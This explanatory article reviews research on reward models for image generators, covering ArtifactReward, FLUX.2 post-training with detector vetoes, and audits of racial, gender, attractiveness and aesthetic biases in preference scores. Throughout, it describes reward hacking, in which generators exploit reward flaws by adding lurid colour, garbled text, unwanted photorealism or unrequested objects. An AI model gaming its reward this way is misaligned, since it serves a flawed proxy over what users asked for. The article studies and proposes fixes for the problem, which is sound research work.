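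One pair of images, made from the prompt "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", had a faulty image and a clean one. GDino scored both 0.4 and ORM scored both 1.0, while HPS scored the faulty image 0.336 and the clean one 0.329. Training on these scores alone would push the generator slightly towards the fault. ArtifactReward, which Hong and colleagues built to detect faults that the other rewards miss, scored the clean image 0.75 and the faulty one 0.27.

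### How ArtifactReward works

ArtifactReward is an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a carefully chosen question. The model looks at an image and answers yes or no to whether it contains artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no", as a share of the probabilities of the two answers:

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

Hong and colleagues used about 200 generated images, some clean and some faulty, to improve the wording of the question. They began with a single sentence asking whether anything in the image looked unrealistic. An automatic procedure found the images the model misjudged, proposed reasons for the mistakes and rewrote the question in several ways. It scored each version by the probability the model gave to the correct answers, kept the best few and repeated the process. Their example of a finished question tells the model to look for irregular lighting, misplaced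 objects, blending errors and other anomalies that affect realism, but to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

The 80 per cent accuracy may be an overestimate. Hong and colleagues do not say that they kept the images used to choose the question separate from the 202 pairs used to test it. If the sets overlap, the procedure would have favoured wording that happened to suit the test. The risk is smaller than if they had retrained the whole network on those images, because they changed only the wording of a short question, but testing on new pairs would give a fairer estimate.

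Better evidence comes from using ArtifactReward in training. Hong and colleagues repeated the four runs with it as an additional reward, then tested the results on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some general knowledge. For example, one prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, so the image should show mooncakes. GPT-4o scores each image for consistency with the prompt (70 per cent of the overall score), realism (20 per cent) and aesthetic quality (10 per cent).

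| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Janus-Pro-1B) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| GDino | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.329 |
| GDino + ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.382 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.370 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.396 |
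| HPS + GDino | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.379 |
| HPS + GDino + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.401 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. Adding it to HPS improved realism from 0.45 to 0.58, which accounted for nearly all the overall gain, as consistency barely changed. The aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, which Hong and colleagues regard as an expected trade-off because the pictures no longer had such exaggerated colours. The aesthetic score did not fall when they added ArtifactReward to GDino or ORM, neither of which had encouraged vivid colour.

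ArtifactReward also raised realism from 0.49 to 0.56 in a version trained with T2I-R1, a recipe that combines four rewards (HPS, GDino, ORM and a question-answering model).

The original model, in the top row of the table, scored lower on realism than any of the trained versions, which complicates the account of reward hacking. At this size, even the HPS run improved the pictures overall by GPT-4o's judgement, despite the lurid colours and malformed objects. Hong and colleagues also trained a version of Janus-Pro with seven billion parameters. Training it with HPS lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and the overall score from 0.469 to 0.451, while the aesthetic score rose from 0.55 to 0.65. This result fits the working definition of reward hacking much better. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism to 0.66, well above the original model's score.

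GPT-4o is itself a VLM judge, and Pyatko's wine glass example shows that it can miss an obvious fault. Qwen and GPT-4o may also miss some of the same faults, which would make ArtifactReward look more effective than it is.

### What the comparison establishes about cause

The four runs use the same starting model and prompts, so the differences between them are good evidence of what each reward does. Hong and colleagues plot only one curve for each reward, so some of the differences could be due to chance, but they saw similar trends in the larger model. Clark and colleagues had also found that HPS makes pictures more colourful, using a different generator and training method, so HPS itself is probably the cause.

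The comparison does not explain why HPS favours vivid colour. The people whose choices trained it may have liked vivid pictures, or vivid pictures may have had some other advantage, such as coming from better generators. Both explanations would give the same result in these runs. Telling them apart would require changing only the colour of an image and asking people to choose between the versions.

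The structural artefacts are harder to trace because they appeared in every run. Janus-Pro may have drawn warped rackets before any of this training. In the larger model, Hong and colleagues tracked artefacts throughout training and found that none of the rewards effectively reduced them, but this does not show that the rewards caused them. Artefacts became less common in the runs with ArtifactReward, which penalises them, so the lack of such a penalty helps explain why they persisted, wherever they came from.

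A similar experiment could test the preference explanation for the rings. Developers would count rings in pictures from the checkpoint before post-training, train one copy on each reward and count again. If rings became more common only in the copy trained on human preferences, that reward would be the likely source. None of the eight scores that Hong and colleagues tracked measures unrequested objects, so their graphs would not necessarily show an increase in rings. Developers also train commercial models on several rewards together, and a reward may have a different effect in a mixture, so a second test could retrain the model with one reward removed from the full mixture.

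### Why a fault detector would pass a ring

ArtifactReward would probably not have prevented the rings. Its question covers lighting, placement, blending and realism, and a well-drawn ring on the correct finger passes all four. Like other reward models, it also scores one picture at a time, so its score can't reflect how common rings have become.

If ArtifactReward gives the same score to equally well-formed hands with and without a ring, adding it doesn't remove the bonus for the ring itself. Adding it could even make rings more common if well-formed hands are more likely to have them, as in the invented example of 200 hands.

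GDino would not help either in Hong and colleagues' setup, where it searches only for objects named in the prompt. But developers can tell a detector to search for other things. Clark and colleagues did this with the prompt "a farmer market", which originally gave pictures with people in the background. They penalised the generator whenever a detector found people, and after training the pictures contained only vegetables. The same method should work for rings once somebody has noticed them, though developers would have to switch off the penalty for prompts that ask for a ring or imply one, such as "a wedding portrait".

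## Unrequested text and unwanted photorealism in FLUX.2

Ban and colleagues used targeted penalties of this kind on FLUX.2-dev, an open image model with 32 billion parameters from Black Forest Labs. They trained the model on a mixture of rewards, found two recurring faults among its failures and trained a second version with a penalty for each. Most of the team belongs to Arena, which also supplied the votes, the reward model and the public leaderboard that tested the result.

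### Training on votes alone

Each update compared pictures made for the same prompt, as in Krea 2's reinforcement learning, and used 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts. To measure quality separately from the reward, Ban and colleagues had a VLM judge, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare each trained version with the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts from Arena users. Gemini judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A win rate of 0.5 means the two models are equally good. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then judged the same comparisons.

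By this measure, training on the preference reward alone achieved almost nothing, although the reward kept rising. The best checkpoint had a win rate of 0.507 according to Gemini (95 per cent confidence interval 0.480 to 0.533) and 0.417 according to GPT-5.4. Gemini also judged looks and faithfulness to the prompt separately. The pictures stayed at least as attractive as the original model's, but as training went on they followed the prompt less closely and drifted towards generic decoration. Ban and colleagues attribute this to the use of a single score for everything, which lets a gain in looks, which is easier to achieve, make up for a missing object.

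Other generators have shown the same pattern. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3, a later version of the Human Preference Score. Its HPSv3 score rose by 33 per cent while faithfulness fell by about 14 per cent. *GARDO* (2025) reports that FLUX.1-dev, an older relative of FLUX.2, tended to add unnecessary or even unwanted details after training on HPSv2 with a standard method.

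### Checklists and the intent gate

To fix this, *Arena-T2I Hard* added a second reward for faithfulness to the prompt. Like Krea's prompt-following reward, it uses a checklist. Each prompt is turned into an average of about 18 yes/no questions, and the reward is the share that a VLM judge answers with "yes". Some questions depend on others, so if a prompt asks for tiny skulls and the picture has none, the question about their size automatically counts as "no".

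Ban and colleagues found that this reward did badly by itself, because the pictures lost detail and sometimes the requested style. Combining it with the preference reward worked much better but introduced its own unrequested objects. One prompt was for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The trained model drew the steam but also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that extra objects make the required concepts easier to recognise, which would raise the checklist score directly, much as near-legible lettering raised the score in Black and colleagues' experiment.

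They therefore added a constraint reward, which penalises things that should not be in the picture. It uses questions such as whether the background is plain, or whether the picture is free of prominent objects and decoration that nobody requested. Applying these questions to every prompt also removed harmless background detail, and one background became a flat white field.

Their solution was an intent gate. Before training, a language model sorted the 10,000 training prompts by how much freedom they leave the generator:

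- Strict prompts (31 per cent), such as a request for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background", get the full set of constraint questions.
- Neutral prompts (44 per cent) get questions only about constraints that the user stated.
- Open prompts (24 per cent), such as "cat in red moccasins", get none.

Two of the researchers checked the labels on 400 prompts. They agreed with the software on 78 per cent of them, and on 89.5 per cent when judging only whether a prompt was strict.

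| Rewards used in training | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| Faithfulness | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Both, plus constraints on every prompt | 0.605 | 0.556 |
| Both, plus constraints with the intent gate | 0.642 | 0.561 |

The gate had almost no benefit in these runs, according to GPT-5.4. But when Ban and colleagues replaced Arena's reward model with PickScore, the gate had a clear benefit according to both judges.

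The gate limits how much the constraint reward could discourage unrequested wedding rings. A short prompt such as "a hand holding a cup" would probably count as open, so the system would not check for unrequested objects. Even under a strict prompt, the judge would have to classify a thin gold band as prominent or decorative for the ring to be penalized.

### The audit of 205 failures

The model in the bottom row of the table was the best of this first stage. Ban and colleagues examined 205 of its failures and found two recurring patterns. These failures were probably the comparisons it had lost, since Gemini preferred the original model in both orders on 204 of the 1,000 prompts.

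The trained version of FLUX.2-dev added garbled or unrequested text to images and drifted towards photorealism. In the published example of the text problem, the prompt asked for no lettering, but the trained model covered a napkin in meaningless strings. When another prompt asked for the storybook style of the Swedish illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original model drew an illustration, while the trained version produced something much closer to a photograph.

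In January 2026, Arena listed art and text rendering among the areas where FLUX.2-dev did well compared with other models, so post-training seems to have damaged things the model was good at. The garbled text may not have been entirely new, though. In its official instructions for expanding FLUX.2 prompts, Black Forest Labs says to specify the exact wording on signs, labels and screens because the model otherwise generates gibberish. If the original model already did this, post-training could have amplified an existing tendency. The prompt expander could also have added requests for lettering that the user never mentioned, but the original model received the same expanded prompts, so this alone can't explain a difference between the two models.

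The drift toward photorealism could come from the mix of prompts. Roughly 43 per cent of requests on Arena are for photorealistic or cinematic pictures, according to the same analysis. Photographic texture and lighting would help a picture win many of those votes. A reward model that takes the prompt as input could learn to reward these features only when the user wants a photograph. If it identifies the requested style imperfectly, it will also reward them to some extent in storybook illustrations, just as a model that assesses hands imperfectly still rewards rings. Nobody has tested this explanation, and voters may simply like photorealism more than their prompts suggest.

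More votes improved the generator, but even the full set of about 5.6 million did not eliminate unrequested text or unwanted photorealism. Ban and colleagues repeated the first stage with reward models trained on smaller sets of votes. The generator's win rate rose from 0.537 with about 10,000 votes to 0.607 with 100,000, 0.611 with 500,000 and 0.642 with the full set.

They do not report how often either fault occurred in the original or trained model. The audit also covered only failures, so it was unlikely to reveal a detail that does no harm in comparisons. For example, a neat ring on a well-formed hand would mostly appear in pictures that win.

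### A higher leaderboard score despite the faults

In blind public comparisons on Arena's leaderboard, the same first-stage version scored 1190.3, while the original FLUX.2-dev scored 1132.8. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 57.5 points means winning about 58 per cent of direct comparisons. Because the model had improved overall, it had not hacked its reward by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Ban and colleagues nevertheless call both habits reward hacking.

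The leaderboard gain is some evidence that training did not exploit the reward model's own mistakes, because it comes from fresh human votes. If training had found pictures that the reward model overrated and people disliked, the score should have fallen. But the reward model was trained on earlier votes from the same site, so it also learned the voters' habits. If voters tend to choose the more photographic picture even after asking for an illustration, photorealism raises both the reward and the leaderboard score. Most prompts may also never trigger the fault, in which case better lighting and composition on those prompts would easily outweigh it in the average.

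Arena uses reward models to estimate the scores of new models before enough people have voted. In a test on models released after the reward model's training data ended, the estimated and actual rankings had a correlation above 0.98. The test appears to have involved language models, although Arena uses the same method for images. The high correlation shows that the reward model predicts votes well, but not that votes capture everything users asked for. It also provides little evidence about generators trained specifically to raise that reward model's score, for which the predictions are most likely to fail.

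*Arena-T2I Hard* compared votes with faithfulness on 310 long, demanding prompts from Arena users, each with about 30 checklist questions. Recraft V4 came fourth of 11 systems for faithfulness but ranked only 29th on the leaderboard. HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked higher on the leaderboard, at 15th, but came tenth for faithfulness. Ban and colleagues call leaderboard rank a weak proxy. Its rank correlation with faithfulness was about 0.6 across the 11 systems, so a high rank is some evidence of faithfulness, but large exceptions are possible.

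Adding more rewards of the same type does not help either. The same study trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a weighted sum of four preference rewards. The trained model won only 38 per cent of comparisons with the original, which the study attributes to all four rewards sharing a bias towards looks.

### Detectors for the two faults

For the second stage, Ban and colleagues wrote one detector for each fault. Both detectors are questions to a VLM judge, and they stay the same for every prompt.

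The text detector checks every picture individually for garbled, misspelled or meaningless text, and for text that repeats many times by mistake. It does not check whether the user wanted any text, so a correctly spelled but unrequested sign would pass.

Photorealism is harder to judge from a single picture, because there is no fixed point at which an illustration becomes too photographic. The second detector therefore compares two pictures for the same prompt, one from the model in training and one from the frozen original. It picks the more photorealistic picture or marks them as equal, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. This measures how much training has changed the style relative to the original model. The same kind of comparison could also detect an increase in rings, but it would miss rings that the original model already drew.

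The style detector must not penalise pictures for being photographic when the user wanted a photograph, so it runs only if the prompt specifies a non-photographic style, such as a colouring book page, and a picture from the original model is available for comparison. Removing the check on whether a detector applies reduced the win rate from 0.635 to 0.559. When PickScore replaced Arena's reward model, the win rate as judged by Gemini was almost the same without the check (0.570) as with it (0.571), so the size of the benefit depends on the rest of the reward.

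### The one-sided veto

A detector's verdict can only lower a picture's score. If R is the total from the other rewards, a one-sided veto can be written in its simplest form as

R′ = R, if the detector does not apply or finds no fault;
R′ = R_low, if the detector applies and finds a fault.

Here R_low is a score low enough that training will not reinforce the picture, such as the lowest score in its group.

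Suppose the generator makes four pictures for a storybook prompt, with scores of 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The first picture looks like a photograph, but its score is far above the average of 1.1, so training would make pictures like it more common. The veto reduces its score to 0.4 and the average to 0.7. Training now makes the photographic picture less likely and the second and third more likely.

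If each of the three acceptable pictures instead gets a bonus of 0.5, their scores become 1.7, 1.3 and 0.9, and the average of all four is 1.475. The photographic picture's score of 2.0 is still above the average, so training continues to reinforce it. Unlike a veto, a small bonus can be outweighed by a high enough score for looks.

A larger bonus would solve that problem, but the generator could then raise its score by making blank, simple pictures. A picture with no lettering cannot contain garbled lettering, and a flat, plain drawing is unlikely to look like a photograph. Under the veto, a picture that passes keeps the score it already had, so plainness adds nothing to it.

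The way Ban and colleagues combine rewards probably makes this difference larger. They rescale each reward so that its scores have the same spread across a batch of pictures. If 98 per cent of the pictures in a batch pass the detector, its rescaled verdicts still vary as much as the preference scores do, and they keep that much influence however rare the fault becomes. A veto leaves the scores of the 98 per cent unchanged and has no influence once the fault disappears.

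Ban and colleagues found that the second-stage model had a win rate of 0.635 with the veto and 0.526 when they added compliance as a further reward with the same weight as the others. The veto also gave the higher win rate with PickScore as the preference reward (0.571 versus 0.419), with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and on 791 prompts from a separate public benchmark.

The evidence that the vetoes fixed the two faults is less direct. The second-stage model did no better overall than the first, which had a win rate of 0.642, but it won for different reasons. Clean text accounted for 9 per cent of its wins, compared with 3 per cent for the first-stage model, and faithfulness for 16 per cent, compared with 9. These figures suggest that the text detector worked, but a count of garbled pictures before and after would have shown whether it did.

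### Averaging the two models

Neither model was simply better. The first lost clearly to the original on 204 prompts and the second on 234, but only 92 of these were the same prompts. Ban and colleagues therefore combined the models. Training had left the original weights fixed and learned a set of adjustments to them, so they could take the average of the two sets:

Δ = ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂.

The combined model reached a win rate of 0.660. Averaging two checkpoints from the second-stage run gave 0.644, so most of the benefit seems to come from mixing models trained on different rewards. On the public leaderboard, the combined model scored 1202.1, about 12 points above the first-stage version and 69 above the original.

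Half of the model's adjustments come from the run with no vetoes, which might have brought back some of the garbled text and unwanted photorealism. The model won 56 per cent of comparisons on the prompts that only the first-stage model had clearly lost, which suggests that it kept at least part of the second model's improvement. It won 40 per cent on the prompts that only the second model had lost.

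### One seed and two base models

Ban and colleagues trained each version with one random seed, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. The gap between the veto and the added reward is large and recurs across several tests, so it is probably real. The gap between 0.642 and 0.660 could easily be due to chance, although the leaderboard ranks the two in the same order.

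Gemini models also wrote the study's checklist questions, sorted the prompts by intent, expanded the test prompts and judged the results. Nobody audited the faithfulness questions by hand. The judges may therefore have missed the same faults as the rewards. This makes the human votes on the leaderboard an important check, despite their connection to the reward model.

The only other base model was Ideogram 4, which has 9.3 billion parameters. Training it on the preference reward alone reduced its win rate to 0.266, while the first-stage mixture raised it to 0.553. Ban and colleagues saw no clear reward hacking in the first-stage version, so they did not test the detectors or the veto on this model. They had added a reward for accurate lettering after finding that post-training could badly damage the text in the model's images. That reward skips prompts that ask for no text, so it would not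 have directly discouraged unrequested text. It is not known why Ideogram 4 avoided both this problem and unwanted photorealism.

The detectors cover only the faults that the audit found. If further training introduced a new fault, both questions could miss it, and the developers would have to notice it themselves and write a third question.

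## Reward models that favour certain people and styles

The prompt "a photo of a doctor" does not specify the doctor's race, sex or age, but the generator has to draw a particular person. This makes errors harder to identify than an obvious defect such as meaningless letters on a napkin. Several audits have found that reward models give higher scores to images of some groups of people, and to some styles, even when the prompt asks for the opposite.

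The reward model may have copied such a preference from the raters. It may also be mistaken, because it learned a coincidence in the votes or applied a real taste where raters would not. The preference may also come from pretraining. Many reward models start from a network already trained on captioned pictures, such as CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text, and this network can have biases of its own. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) demonstrates such inheritance for language models. Reward models trained from different base models gave different rewards, even when the source and quantity of the preference data were controlled.

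The origin matters for the remedy. Better-balanced votes can correct a coincidence, but if raters share the taste, more votes will only confirm it.

### The demographic audit

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested three reward models trained on human votes (PickScore, ImageReward and HPS) and two scores that measure only how well a picture matches its prompt (CLIP and VQAScore). They used three existing collections of matched pictures, in which people of different races and genders appear in the same pose, job or setting. They paired the pictures with prompts such as "a photo of a nurse" or "a photo of an honest person", rescaled the scores to a common spread and fitted

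score ≈ β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender).

The last three coefficients would be close to zero if a score measured only quality and the pictures were equally good, but they were not. Occupations produced the largest gaps. On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the biggest gender gap named an occupation. Pictures of men tended to score higher in occupations that employ mostly men in the US, and likewise for women. The many exceptions were all mainly female occupations in which men still scored higher. The effect was weaker in pictures that showed a uniform or a workplace.

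The gaps between races varied in size, but the order was consistent. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". VQAScore ranked pictures of White people highest for flattering prompts and much lower for unflattering ones.

The matching was imperfect. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that the pictures in a set can also differ in earrings, facial hair or small background details, so some of a gap could come from those details rather than the person.

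They then measured how optimising for these scores changes a generator's pictures. They used ReNO, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adjusts the starting noise in small steps so that the picture scores higher. They first searched for noise that would produce, for example, a Black female doctor from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. Starting from that noise, they ran 100 steps of ReNO with the same prompt. Software classified the 1,800 pictures before and after by comparing them with portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender. The table gives the percentage of each group that the software classified as White afterwards, averaged over three generators.

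| Score maximised | Originally Asian | Originally Black | Originally Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93.2% | 86.1% | 88.5% |
| ImageReward | 83.7% | 80.5% | 64.1% |
| CLIP | 40.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% |
| PickScore | 30.6% | 8.0% | 24.4% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 15.6% | 5.7% | 38.5% |
| Control | 15.0% | 10.4% | 33.3% |

The control is a formula based on the amount of fine detail in a picture, and it uses no training data. Its results show that some people would have changed under almost any optimisation, probably because the generators draw White people by default and the starting noise was unusual. HPS and ImageReward changed far more people than the control did. As a second check, Abdel Magid and colleagues minimised the HPS score instead of maximising it, and only 23.6 per cent of the Black people became White.

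Maximising ImageReward also turned 39 per cent of the women into men and 10 per cent of the men into women. Maximising PickScore changed race little more than the control did, but it sexualised people. In a separate test with prompts such as "full body photo of a female riding a bike", it raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as unsafe for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

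The link between gender and occupation also appears in CLIP and VQAScore, which were not trained on preference votes, so reward models could have inherited it from captioned photographs. The shift towards White faces is harder to attribute. HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on votes, had a much larger effect than CLIP, which suggests that the votes strengthened a bias it inherited from CLIP. However, ReNO gives each score a different weight, so the sizes of these effects are not strictly comparable. PickScore was also fine-tuned from CLIP on votes but stayed close to the control, so the cause may be specific to the votes or images used to train HPS.

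In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) counted how often annotators chose pictures of a given gender or ethnicity for 42 verbs, and concluded that the choices may favour Western-centric looks. But if the generators drew White people more skilfully, raters who cared only about skill would have produced the same imbalance, just as raters who ignore rings can produce a bonus for rings. To test whether raters prefer certain looks, researchers would need to have them compare equally well-made pictures of different people.

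### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, ran a test of this kind for attractiveness. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and said that all the faces were AI-generated. Two faces in each set were real photographs, and the main analysis compared only those two, which removes most differences in image quality. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the photograph they later rated as more attractive, whether they were ranking by "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.0018) or "aesthetic preference" (p = 0.0006), though the effect was stronger with the second wording. Because participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, their rankings could have influenced their ratings.

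Mannering and colleagues then used editing software to strengthen or weaken 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 portraits, and correlated the strength of each edit with the change in score. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation in four of the five models trained on human votes: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). It was not among the top five for CLIP, the encoder from which several of these models started. The human raters also have this preference, so the reward models most likely learned it from them rather than from CLIP.

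ImageReward had a weaker correlation, 0.30. Its annotators' instructions put less emphasis on personal taste, which fits the finding that the wording of the question affects the bias.

In the same test, adding earrings tended to raise the score from LAION-Aesthetics, a widely used predictor of aesthetic ratings (correlation 0.34), while adding a necklace tended to lower the score from ImageReward (−0.34). This is only indirect evidence about rings, because the software may also have changed other things about the face, and the test used portraits rather than pictures of hands. But it suggests that one reward model could score an image higher for including a ring while another scores it lower.

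Optimising for a reward model can make faces more attractive even when the prompt asks for unattractive ones. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α initially produced faces with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of ReNO with HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87. The HPS score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, although it is supposed to reflect the prompt. Fine-tuning the generator itself had a similar effect. Faces became more attractive, younger and more often female when Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on HPSv2.1 and when a smaller face generator was trained on PickScore.

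The direction of such changes can depend on the prompt. In a ReNO test of 300 pictures made from prompts about faces, Mannering and colleagues found that HPSv2.1 turned 61 men into women and only 3 women into men. With the occupation prompts in the demographic audit, HPS turned slightly more women into men (16 per cent) than men into women (13 per cent). The results of an audit that uses only one kind of prompt could therefore be the opposite of what users see with another kind.

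### Pictures that are meant to be ugly

Users sometimes want a picture that is blurred, bleak or badly lit. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested whether reward models score such a picture highly when the prompt asks for it. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions so that each asked for two to four qualities that people usually consider bad, such as clashing colours, noise or a negative mood. Ten generators, including versions of FLUX and Stable Diffusion, made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten caption. A vision-language model judged which picture in each pair better matched the rewritten caption, and its ratings agreed well with people's.

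The reward models then scored both pictures against the rewritten caption. The table shows how often the picture that better matched the caption received the higher score.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 96.5% |
| CLIP (no preference training) | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

Random choice would score 50 per cent, so HPSv3 did worse than chance. In one example, the caption specified a dark, noisy picture with poor lighting. HPSv3 scored the picture that matched the caption at 0.17 and the clean picture that didn't at 11.56.

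PickScore, ImageReward, MPS and HPSv2.1 all start from either CLIP or BLIP, another network that matches pictures to text. CLIP and BLIP handled the rewritten captions better than any of these four models, so the bias probably came from preference training rather than the encoder. HPSv3 has a different starting point, so this comparison can't show whether the same is true of it.

Guo and colleagues ran a cleaner test with emotions, editing a picture of a happy face to look sad, angry or afraid while changing little else. In one example, HPSv3 scored the happy version 14.6, the sad one 12.8, the angry one 11.4 and the frightened one 10.6, although the prompts described negative emotions. For prompts describing anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher only 19 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for BLIP.

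Guo and colleagues found a similar result with real photographs. They collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure, and generated a clean picture of the same content for each. HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, even though the prompt described the photograph's style.

HPSv3 also gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI pictures typically score between 10 and 15. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would rank them tenth of 12 on a leaderboard of image generators. These scores are weaker evidence of a mistake than the prompt tests, because HPSv3's raters might have preferred a glossy picture to *The Scream*. In that case, the low score would accurately predict their taste.

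The prompt tests probably show reward models applying a real human preference too widely. Most people who ask for a picture of a train prefer a sharp one. A reward model that learns this from ordinary prompts may still reward sharpness when somebody asks for a blurred train. This is an error only if raters shown the unusual prompt would choose the blurred picture. The people in Guo and colleagues' check judged which picture matched the prompt, not which one they preferred, so some raters may share HPSv3's preference even for unusual prompts.

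The generators changed in the same direction. In about 64 per cent of cases, DanceFlux, a version of FLUX trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores, made a picture from the rewritten caption that matched that caption no better than its picture from the original caption did. It was also worse than the FLUX model it started from at drawing angry, frightened and sad faces, and better at drawing happy ones. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore made its pictures more conventionally attractive, but did not significantly reduce how often the rewritten caption produced the better-matching picture.

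Some of these tastes belong to a small group of raters. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) tested the LAION-Aesthetics predictor on 81,444 works from the online art encyclopedia WikiArt. Researchers commonly use a score of 6.5 as the threshold for a high-quality picture. Of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Parisian street scenes, 208 reached it. Only one of the 762 works by Picasso did, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. Taylor and colleagues found that the predictor's training ratings came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures selected with this predictor, so these raters' taste influenced the generator's base rates before any post-training.

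### Richly detailed pictures

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that reward models built on CLIP and BLIP give unduly low scores to pictures with rich detail. Their explanation starts with how CLIP compares a picture v with a text t, which they approximate as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v)).

Here I(t) and I(v) are the amounts of information in the text and the picture, and I(v; t) is the amount they share. Suppose the text contains 100 units. A plain picture with 150 units, 90 of them shared, scores 90 / √(100 × 150), or about 0.73. A richer picture with 250 units, 95 of them shared, scores only 0.60, although it covers more of the text. The formula is informal, but it shows why a similarity measure can penalise a picture for including details the prompt leaves out.

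To test this, Ba and colleagues used a language model to expand 360,000 prompts and generated a detailed picture from each. They paired each detailed picture with a simpler one that a person had chosen for the original prompt. PickScore scored the detailed picture higher in 75 per cent of pairs, HPSv2 in 72 per cent, ImageReward in 58 per cent and CLIP in 53 per cent. The claim therefore seems too strong for PickScore and HPSv2, which usually favoured the detailed picture. The results fit a milder account, in which CLIP's training objective rewards detail little or not at all and human votes partly correct for this.

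The test also assumes that the detailed picture is always better, but no rater compared the two. Ba and colleagues have some separate evidence that people like such pictures. They trained a new reward model that takes only the picture as input and ranks detailed ones highest, then used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Ten annotators chose the fine-tuned model's pictures over the original model's in 71 per cent of comparisons.

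The inherited leaning and the raters' taste could have opposite effects on the score of an image with an unrequested ring. A score that behaved exactly like the formula would fall slightly when a ring appeared, because the ring adds information that the prompt does not contain, while a taste for detail would raise the score. HPSv2's results suggest that the effect of taste can be larger. This fits with what GARDO reports, that FLUX.1-dev added unnecessary details after training on HPSv2.

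### Average taste as a default

When a prompt leaves a detail unspecified, the generator still has to draw something, and what most people like is a sensible default. Somebody who asks for a picture of a beach probably wants good light and a level horizon. Guo and colleagues accept this, and object only when the default overrides what the user asked for. The faces that became attractive despite the prompt's instructions are a clear example.

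The argument also assumes that the reward represents average taste, which is doubtful for HPSv3. Guo and colleagues report that its annotators qualified only if they agreed with professional artists at least 80 per cent of the time, and that its developers kept only pairs of pictures on which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95 per cent. These filters make the votes less noisy but remove many of the cases in which people's tastes differ. For race and gender, it isn't clear that the scores reflect anyone's taste.

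A reward model that accurately captures raters' average preference can still produce a poor default once a generator is trained to maximise it. Suppose that 55 per cent of raters prefer pictures with warm light to equally good pictures with cool light, and that the generator starts with half of each. A Bradley–Terry reward model would score warm light higher by log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the optimal generator uses warm light in 55 per cent of pictures, matching the share of raters who prefer it. At β = 0.05, it uses warm light in 98 per cent, so the 45 per cent of raters who prefer cool light would almost never see it unless they asked for it.

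Having to ask for different lighting is a small inconvenience. But a slight preference among raters would be a poor reason to draw nearly every doctor as the same race, and many users would not think to specify a race.

A model can follow unusual requests and still have narrow defaults. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Google's Nano Banana was among the best at producing ugly or bleak pictures on request. It is also one of the models the DeepMind panel may have been discussing when they mentioned the wedding rings.

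## Experiments that plant a false correlation on purpose

The audits found clear biases in reward models, but rarely showed whether a bias came from the raters' taste, a coincidence in their votes or the network the reward model started from. Experimenters can avoid this uncertainty by creating the coincidence themselves. They choose an irrelevant feature, make it appear with good answers in the training data, and remove or reverse the link in the test data. If accuracy falls and nothing else has changed, the model was relying on the planted feature. The experimenters also know the right answer for every pair, so they can measure how well a remedy works.

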